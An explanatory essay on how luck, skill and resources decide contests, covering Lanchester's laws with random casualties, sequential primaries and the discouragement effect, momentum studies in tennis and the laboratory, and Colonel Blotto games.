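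To have an 84% chance of beating 100 equally good fighters, an army needs about 8 more fighters than its opponent (8%). Against 10,000 it needs about 82 more (0.8%), and against a million about 816 more (0.08%). Small percentage advantages therefore matter much more in large battles.

The next table compares the chances of winning for a side with a 10% advantage. In the duels column, fighters meet one at a time, as in Lanchester's ancient battles, so a fight between two sides of N is a best of 2N − 1.

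| Fighters on the other side | Ratio form, r = 1, 10% more skill | Duels, 10% more effective | Square law, 10% more effective | Square law, 10% more fighters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 58% | 57% | 65% |
| 100 | 52% | 75% | 72% | 88% |
| 1,000 | 52% | 98% | 97% | over 99.9% |

A 10% advantage in effectiveness counts for slightly more in duels than under the square law. Under the square law, a side that loses a few fighters to bad luck is weaker for the rest of the battle, so the law amplifies early luck along with skill. Extra fighters, however, count for more under the square law than in duels.

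An outnumbered side has some chance of winning by luck only when few people are fighting. One gunfighter who is 10% more effective beats two ordinary ones 19% of the time. Two such gunfighters beat four ordinary ones 10% of the time, and ten beat 20 less than 1% of the time.

The random model also gives a different result when two armies of N fighters each are equally matched. Lanchester's equations predict no survivors, whereas the random model predicts that the winner will have about 1.05 × N^(3/4) fighters left. That is about 33 of 100, but only 1,050 of 10,000. The exponent is 3/4 because luck makes the square of the number of survivors proportional to N^1.5.

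A side can also win after falling behind. Kearney and Martin estimate that the stronger side keeps its advantage throughout the battle with probability 1 − 2u, where u is the chance of an upset. A favourite with an 84% chance of winning therefore leads throughout 68% of the time. In the other 32% of battles, the two sides become equal at some point, and each side wins about half of those battles.

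This model probably leaves out most of the luck in real wars, because it has no luck that affects a whole army at once. It gives 1,000 soldiers a 97.5% chance of beating 950 equally good ones, which is too high for a real battle.

Liang and Zhong's random square law assumes that luck grows with the scale of an engagement, because the fog of war thickens in larger battles. In their equations, multiplying both armies by the same number leaves each side's chance of winning unchanged, as in the ratio form. Their assumption about luck is wrong for independent casualties but reasonable for a commander's mistakes. Whether small edges decide large battles therefore depends on how much of the luck affects an army's soldiers together.

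### Choosing which risks to run

The coin-flip model treats luck as a fixed feature of the game, but a capable player can do better by choosing opponents, stakes and the number of contests.

Poker players choose their opponents, and professionals buy statistics on other players to find weak ones. Duersch and colleagues found that the average rating gap between opponents was 1.32 standard deviations in two-player poker but 0.66 in chess. If ratings follow a bell curve, random pairing would give an average gap of about 1.13, so poker opponents are less evenly matched than random pairs and chess opponents are more evenly matched. At poker's average gap, the better player wins about 54% of matches. At half that gap, the better player would win about 52% and would need four times as many matches to distinguish this advantage from luck with the same confidence.

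Players can also choose how much to stake, so a ceiling on the share of hands they win does not limit their winnings. Suppose that a coin flip decides who wins each hand of a card game, but a skilled player gains 1.1 chips on each hand won and loses 1 chip on each hand lost. The player wins only about half the hands but is ahead after 1,000 hands about 93% of the time.

The size of the bets matters even more when one side is much richer. Suppose that two players bet one chip at a time until one has none left, and the first player's odds of winning each bet are 1.1 to 1. If the first starts with A chips and the second with B, the first wins everything with probability

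(1 − 1.1^(−A)) / (1 − 1.1^(−(A + B)))

The table gives this chance when the second player has ten times as much money.

| Bets the poorer player can afford to lose | Poorer player's chance of winning everything |
|---|---|
| 1 | 14% |
| 5 | 38% |
| 10 | 61% |
| 20 | 85% |
| 50 | 99% |

With small bets, a player with a 10% edge in skill beats an opponent with ten times the money, because money only lets a player survive losses and does not improve the chance of winning a bet. In the ratio form, resources raise the chance of winning each contest, so in a best of 101 the same edge would be useless against ten times the resources.

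The poorer player wins only if both sides accept small bets. A richer but less skilled opponent would insist on large ones, or on a single bet for everything the poorer player has. On FIBS, two players can agree to keep doubling the stakes so that one game decides a 99-point match. The rating formula would give a player rated 200 points higher a 91% chance in such a match, but the real chance is probably closer to the 56% of a one-point match. Each side therefore gains from being able to control the size of the bets, since large bets reduce the advantage of the side with an edge in each contest.

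## Early leads in best-of-three matches, races and Colonel Blotto games

The figures for repeated contests in poker and backgammon rest on the assumption that each side commits the same resources to every round. But effort usually uses up resources that a side would rather save, so a side that has lost the first round may choose to commit less to the next. An early lead then grows even if the leader was only lucky, and a longer series does not average out the luck.

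### Three battles

*Primaries and the New Hampshire Effect* (Klumpp and Polborn, 2005) analyses this problem for American presidential primaries, in which candidates compete in one state after another. In its simplest example, two equally skilled candidates compete in three states, and whoever wins two takes the prize. Each state is a Tullock lottery (r = 1) in campaign spending. Suppose the prize is worth 100. The analysis starts from the last state.

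If each candidate has won one state, the third is an ordinary lottery for 100. Each candidate spends 25 and wins half the time, so a tie after two states is worth 25 to each.

In the second state, the leader gets 100 by winning and a tie worth 25 by losing, so the leader has 75 at stake. The trailing candidate gets the tie by winning and nothing by losing, so that candidate has 25 at stake. Spending in a lottery is proportional to the stakes, so the leader spends 14.1, the trailing candidate spends 4.7, and the leader wins the second state with probability 3/4.

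The winner of the first state therefore takes the prize with probability 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/2, or 7/8. If the candidates always spent equally, every state would be a coin flip and the probability would be 3/4. Both candidates foresee this advantage, so they spend heavily on the first state. Leading after it is worth 67.2 and trailing is worth 1.6, and each candidate spends a quarter of the difference, 16.4.

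Economists call the trailing side's lower spending the discouragement effect. Even without losing heart, the trailing candidate spends less because winning the second state leads only to another expensive fight. The effect therefore depends on the cost of that fight. At r = 0.5, each candidate would spend only 12.5 on the third state, so a tie is worth 37.5, and the stakes in the second state are 62.5 for the leader and 37.5 for the trailing candidate. The leader then wins the second state 56% of the time and the prize 78% of the time, barely more than with coin flips. At r = 2, the candidates would together spend the whole value of the prize on the third state. A tie is then worth nothing, so the trailing candidate gives up after losing the first state.

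The effect also requires that effort have some other use. A side gains nothing by holding soldiers or computers back from the second battle if they would then stand idle.

### Longer races

In 1987, Harris and Vickers studied races in which each side needs a certain number of victories and chooses its effort for each battle knowing the score. They found that the leader has more reason to try than the follower, and so tends to pull further ahead.

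Klumpp and Polborn calculated the spending for races of up to 99 battles, again working backwards from the end. The table shows how often the winner of the first battle wins the race. The last column gives the same figure for races in which each battle is an independent coin flip.

| Battles in the race | r = 1 | r = 0.5 | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 87.5% | 78% | 75% |
| 5 | 91% | 74% | 69% |
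| 9 | 90.5% | 73% | 64% |
| 19 | 90.5% | 75.5% | 59% |
| 99 | 90.5% | 75% | 54% |

If each battle is a coin flip, one victory counts for less as the series gets longer. In the race at r = 1, the value of a victory hardly changes with the length of the series, and the sides spend 56% of their expected total on the first battle even when 98 others could follow. A side that loses the first three battles spends about 1/5,000 as much as the leader on the fourth.

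A race also magnifies differences in skill. Klumpp and Polborn supposed that each dollar one candidate spends is worth $1.20 of the other's. The better campaigner would win a single battle 54.5% of the time and, if the battles were independent, a best of 19 about 65% of the time. In a 19-battle race, the better campaigner wins 97% of the time, because both sides behave from the start as though that candidate were already ahead. With a prize of 100, the better campaigner spends 5.2 on the first battle and the weaker one spends 0.6.

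Bad luck at the start can still reverse the result. If the weaker campaigner wins the first battle, the two spend 18.9 and 12.9 on the second, and the weaker one wins it 36% of the time. After two defeats, the better campaigner cuts spending to 5.6 against the opponent's 17.3 and will probably lose.

A 10% edge helps much less in a short match. In a best of three at r = 1, the same backward calculation gives the player with the edge a 56% chance of winning, compared with 54% if the battles were independent.

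These results assume that both candidates know who is the better campaigner. Klumpp and Polborn warned that otherwise the early results could mislead the candidates. A weaker candidate who wins the first few states by luck may look stronger, which may lead the rival to give up. The model also sets no limit on either side's budget, so it describes unequal skill but not unequal budgets.

### Prizes for single battles

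A trailing side has more reason to fight if each battle is worth something in itself, such as territory or ticket sales. Konrad and Kovenock showed that such prizes can keep the trailing side fighting even when the higher effort always wins. Without them, a contest of that kind is effectively over after the first battle, because evening the score would lead to an all-pay auction with no expected profit.

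Mago, Sheremeta and Yates (2010), in *Best-of-Three Contests*, added a prize for winning each battle to the ratio form. If the match is worth v and each battle is worth an additional d, a tie after two battles is worth (v + d)(1/2 − r/4) to each side. At r = 1, the leader's stake in the second battle is ¾(v + d), and the trailing side's is d + ¼(v + d). The table gives the stakes for a match worth 100.

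| Decisiveness of each battle | Prize per battle | Leader's stake in the second battle | Trailing side's stake | Leader's chance of winning it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.4 | none | 60 | 40 | 54% |
| r = 0.4 | 25 | 75 | 75 | 50% |
| r = 1 | none | 75 | 25 | 75% |
| r = 1 | 25 | 94 | 56 | 62.5% |
| Higher effort always wins | none | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| Higher effort always wins | 25 | 125 | 25 | 90% |

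The discouragement effect disappears when the prize for each battle is d = rv/(2 − r), where v is the prize for the match and r is the exponent in the Tullock contest success function. If the match prize is 100, a battle prize of 25 is enough at r = 0.4, but at r = 1 it would have to be 100.

### Better players also win early

In real contests, the side that wins the first battle is often the better side, and this alone makes an early lead seem to help in later battles. Suppose battles are independent and the favourite wins each one 75% of the time. The winner of the first battle then wins the second 62.5% of the time and the best-of-three match 81% of the time, although winning one battle has no effect on the next. A test of momentum must therefore compare sides of equal skill or make the early result random.

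If sets are independent, half of best-of-three tennis matches between equal players should end in two sets, as Tennis Abstract's *A Quick Look at the Odds of Three-Setters* explains. With a discouragement effect, more than half should end in two sets, and any third set should be even. Malueg and Yates (2010), in *Testing Contest Theory*, used betting odds to find professional matches between equally skilled players, and their results supported both predictions.

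Betting odds miss some differences between players, such as an injury that nobody knows about. A player who is off form will tend to lose both of the first two sets, which raises the number of short matches even if losing the first set discourages nobody. If the first two sets are split, the player who is better on the day is as likely to have won the first as the second. The order of the wins therefore doesn't show who is stronger, and the winner of the second set should win the third half the time, however unequal the players are. The evenness of third sets is evidence against a boost from having won the latest set, but not against hidden differences in form.

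*Does Success Breed Success* (Gauriot and Page, 2019) uses early results that are closer to random. It looks at tennis points in which the ball bounced very near a line, where a tiny difference decides whether it is in or out. According to Oxera's *Like an economist at Wimbledon*, the study kept only bounces within 6 cm of the line, to limit differences in ability. Winning such a point raised the chance of winning the next one among men, but not among women.

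Gauriot and Page considered the men's result consistent with leaders and followers having different incentives. But leaders have much the same incentives in women's matches, and the theory doesn't explain why women did not respond to them. Greater confidence after winning a point could also explain the men's result. In *How success breeds success*, Descamps, Ke and Page (2022) made early success partly random in a laboratory competition and confirmed that it raised the chance of later success. The randomness removes differences in skill as an explanation, but the early winner may still gain from better incentives, confidence or a belief that the opponent is weak.

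### Spending in the laboratory

Sports results do not show how much effort the players made. Mago and colleagues measured effort directly by having 108 students play best-of-three contests for money. Each student played 20 matches against randomly chosen opponents and chose a bid before each round. A computer then drew the winner using the ratio form's probabilities, and both students paid their bids.

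| Treatment, match worth 100 | Predicted share of matches over in two rounds | Observed share |
|---|---|---|
| r = 1, no prize per round | 75% | 61% |
| r = 1, prize of 25 per round | 62.5% | 58% |
| r = 0.4, prize of 25 per round | 50% | 51% |

The order is as predicted, and first-round winners outspent first-round losers in the second round when r was 1. But without round prizes, the excess over 50% was less than half what the theory predicts, and the difference between 61% and 58% could easily be due to chance. Mago and colleagues found no sign that winning a round gave students a psychological advantage.

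Students also spent far more than the theory predicts. Without round prizes, each spent 60.8 on average instead of the predicted 32, so two opponents together spent more than the prize was worth. Some students spent much more than others, and a habitual heavy spender tends to win both of the first two rounds. Part of the 61% may therefore come from differences between students rather than discouragement.

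The evidence from primaries is weaker still. Klumpp and Polborn list ten nominations between 1976 and 2004 in which no sitting president took part. In six of these, the winner in New Hampshire, traditionally the first primary, became the nominee. They argue that if skill alone explained this, a nominee would do equally well in early and late primaries. In seven of the ten (their text says six), the nominee won a larger share of the primaries in April and May than of those in February and March. This fits the discouragement effect, but it may also be because voters prefer a winner or donors abandon a loser.

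The spending pattern fits the model better. In 1980 George Bush and Ronald Reagan each put about three quarters of their budgets into states that voted before the end of March, although those states had less than a fifth of the delegates. In a model race of 49 states, candidates spend three quarters of their expected total on the first two states when r = 1 and on the first seven when r = 0.5.

### Captured resources and compounding losses

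An early lead can also grow when both sides keep fighting as hard as they can, for example if the winner of each battle takes resources from the loser. Suppose two sides start with 100 units each, commit everything to each battle and have chances of winning in proportion to their units. If the winner captures 50 units each time, the side that wins the first battle of a best-of-three match enters the second with 150 units against 50. It then has a 3/4 chance of winning that battle and a 7/8 chance of winning the match, the same as with the discouragement effect at r = 1.

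Capture favours the richer side more strongly when a war continues until one side has nothing. If there are ten units of resources in total and each battle transfers one, a side with six units wins a single battle 60% of the time and the war 75% of the time. With seven units, it wins the war 91% of the time. A side with a 10% edge in skill but only three units against six has a 35% chance of winning one battle and an 18% chance of winning the war. Unlike the chips in the betting game between a rich and a poor player, each captured unit raises the chance of winning the next battle, so numbers soon outweigh a small edge in skill.

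A lead can also grow within a single battle, without any pause in which to capture resources or reconsider. Under the square law with equal effectiveness α, subtracting one side's loss equation from the other's gives

d(A − B)/dt = α(A − B)

Under the square law, the lead A − B grows exponentially while both armies shrink. If two armies of 1,000 meet and one loses 100 men to a surprise volley before it can reply, the other wins with √(1,000² − 900²), or about 436, survivors, so its lead grows from 100 to 436. Under the linear law, both sides lose men at the same rate, so the lead stays at 100.

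Different remedies work against each of these processes. A side that is losing men faster and faster can retreat, as professional StarCraft players try to do. Retreat does not help against capture if it leaves the winner holding mines or factories. Nor does it address the discouragement effect, in which the trailing side is able to fight on but has no good reason to make the effort. A prize for each battle would give that side a reason to continue.

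All three processes can occur in the same StarCraft game. A player who loses an early fight has a smaller army for the rest of the game, may then lose the workers who gather resources, and may resign before the position is hopeless. Records showing that early leaders usually win would not separate these causes from one another or from a difference in skill. An experiment could do so by randomly giving one of two identical programs a few extra units or a little extra income, then measuring how the gap grows.

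### Fighting every battle at once

Early leads cannot influence effort if both sides must commit their resources to every battle before any result is known. In Klumpp and Polborn's model of simultaneous primaries, the candidates spread their spending evenly over the states. With many states, luck averages out, and the candidate with slightly more effective spending almost certainly wins the majority. The contest therefore approaches an all-pay auction, in which bidders randomize their bids.

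The better campaigner then wins with probability 1 − 1/(2ψ), where ψ is the value of one of this candidate's dollars relative to one of the rival's. A 20% edge gives a 58% chance and a 10% edge a 55% chance, however many states there are. In the sequential race, the chance of winning with the same 20% edge approached certainty. The effect of a small advantage in skill on a long contest thus depends on whether the sides can respond to early results. In the simultaneous version, the weaker candidate may outspend the rival in every state by chance, while in the race the weaker candidate usually has little reason to spend.

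### Colonel Blotto

Klumpp and Polborn's candidates choose how much to spend in total. Colonel Blotto games instead give each side a fixed force, which makes them better suited to unequal resources. Each side divides its force among several fields without seeing the other's plan. The larger force on a field wins it, and each side tries to win as many fields as possible. The mathematician Émile Borel described the game in 1921, and a 1950 memorandum by Gross and Wagner for the United States Air Force gave it its name.

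No fixed plan works when the forces are fairly close in size. An opponent who knew the plan could send slightly more to most fields and almost nothing to the rest. Both sides therefore have to randomise. Roberson solved the game for unequal forces and three or more equally valuable fields in 2006. Kovenock and Roberson (2010), in *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields*, set out his result. Let the stronger side have A units and the weaker side B, with n fields:

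- On each field, the stronger side's force is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 2A/n.
- The weaker side sends nothing to a given field with probability 1 − B/A. Otherwise its force is also equally likely to take any value from 0 to 2A/n.

Suppose 1,000 soldiers face 500 over ten fields. The stronger side sends between 0 and 200 soldiers to each field, averaging 100. The weaker side leaves half the fields empty on average and sends between 0 and 200 soldiers to each of the others. It wins half the fields it contests, or a quarter of all the fields.

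Neither side can improve on this. Against the stronger side's plan, each soldier that the weaker side sends to a field, up to the 200th, raises its chance of winning there by 1/200. Its 500 soldiers therefore win 2.5 fields on average, however it divides them within that limit, and sending more than 200 to one field wastes the extra soldiers. The hard part of Roberson's proof was finding random plans that follow these rules on every field and also add up to exactly 1,000 soldiers for the stronger side and 500 for the weaker.

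The weaker side expects to win a share B/(2A) of the fields. The theorem requires B/A to be more than 2/n, so it covers a side with half the resources only if there are at least five fields. When B/A is below 2/n, the weaker side gets less than the formula gives. If its force is no more than 1/n of the stronger side's, it gets nothing, because the stronger side can match the weaker side's whole force on every field.

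When the larger force always wins a field, luck plays no part in deciding that field. In 1958 Friedman solved a version of the Colonel Blotto game in which a Tullock lottery decides each field. In his solution, both sides spread their forces over all the fields in proportion to the fields' value, and each side's expected share of the total value equals its share of the total resources.

| Weaker side's force, relative to the stronger side's | Share of fields if the larger force always wins | Fewest fields the theorem covers | Share of fields with a lottery on each |
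|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45% | 3 | 47% |
| 50% | 25% | 5 | 33% |
| 25% | 12.5% | 9 | 20% |
| 10% | 5% | 21 | 9% |

Skill can be modeled as a multiplier on force. If an army is half the size of its opponent and each of its units counts as 1.1 ordinary units, it wins 27.5% of the fields on average instead of 25%. Its units would have to be twice as effective for it to win half the fields on average.

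A side that expects to win a quarter of the fields also need not have a one-in-four chance of winning a majority. According to Paarporn and Marden's survey *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), mathematicians have found exact strategies for the majority version only when there are three fields.

### Advance positions, allies and single weak points

Much of the newer work that Paarporn and Marden describe uses General Lotto, a simpler version of Colonel Blotto in which a side's force has to match its budget only on average. The payoffs in the two games are close when there are about ten fields or more.

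In a Colonel Blotto game, a side with twice its opponent's resources wins 75% of the total value if it can keep its plan hidden. If it must place all its forces in advance, where the opponent can see them, it wins only 50%, because the opponent can attack half of the positions with just enough force to take them. If it must place only half of its forces in advance, it still wins about 73%.

When two players defend separate sets of fields against a common enemy, the stronger can gain by giving units to the weaker. Suppose the defenders have 100 and 400 units, the enemy has 300, and the two sets are equally valuable. The enemy does best to send 200 units against the weaker defender and 100 against the stronger, and the defenders then keep 25% and 87.5% of their fields. If the stronger defender gives the weaker one 100 units, the enemy moves about 45 more units towards the weaker defender. The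 weaker defender then keeps 41% of its fields and the stronger keeps 91%. Discarding units never helps, but giving the enemy some of one's fields sometimes does, because the enemy then sends more of its force elsewhere.

The rules for winning can matter more than either side's total resources. Paarporn and Marden describe a defender who must hold all n targets against an attacker who needs to take only one, as in a computer network where a single break-in is enough. The attacker puts everything into one target chosen at random, so the defender must protect all of them equally. The defender's chance of holding them all is the same as if the attacker had n times its budget and each target counted separately.

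An attacker who needs to win only one of ten targets succeeds half the time with a tenth of the defender's resources, and 90% of the time with half. Needing only one target cuts the resources required for an even chance by a factor of ten, with no difference in skill. By comparison, making the attacker's units 10% more effective would cut the number required by only 9%.
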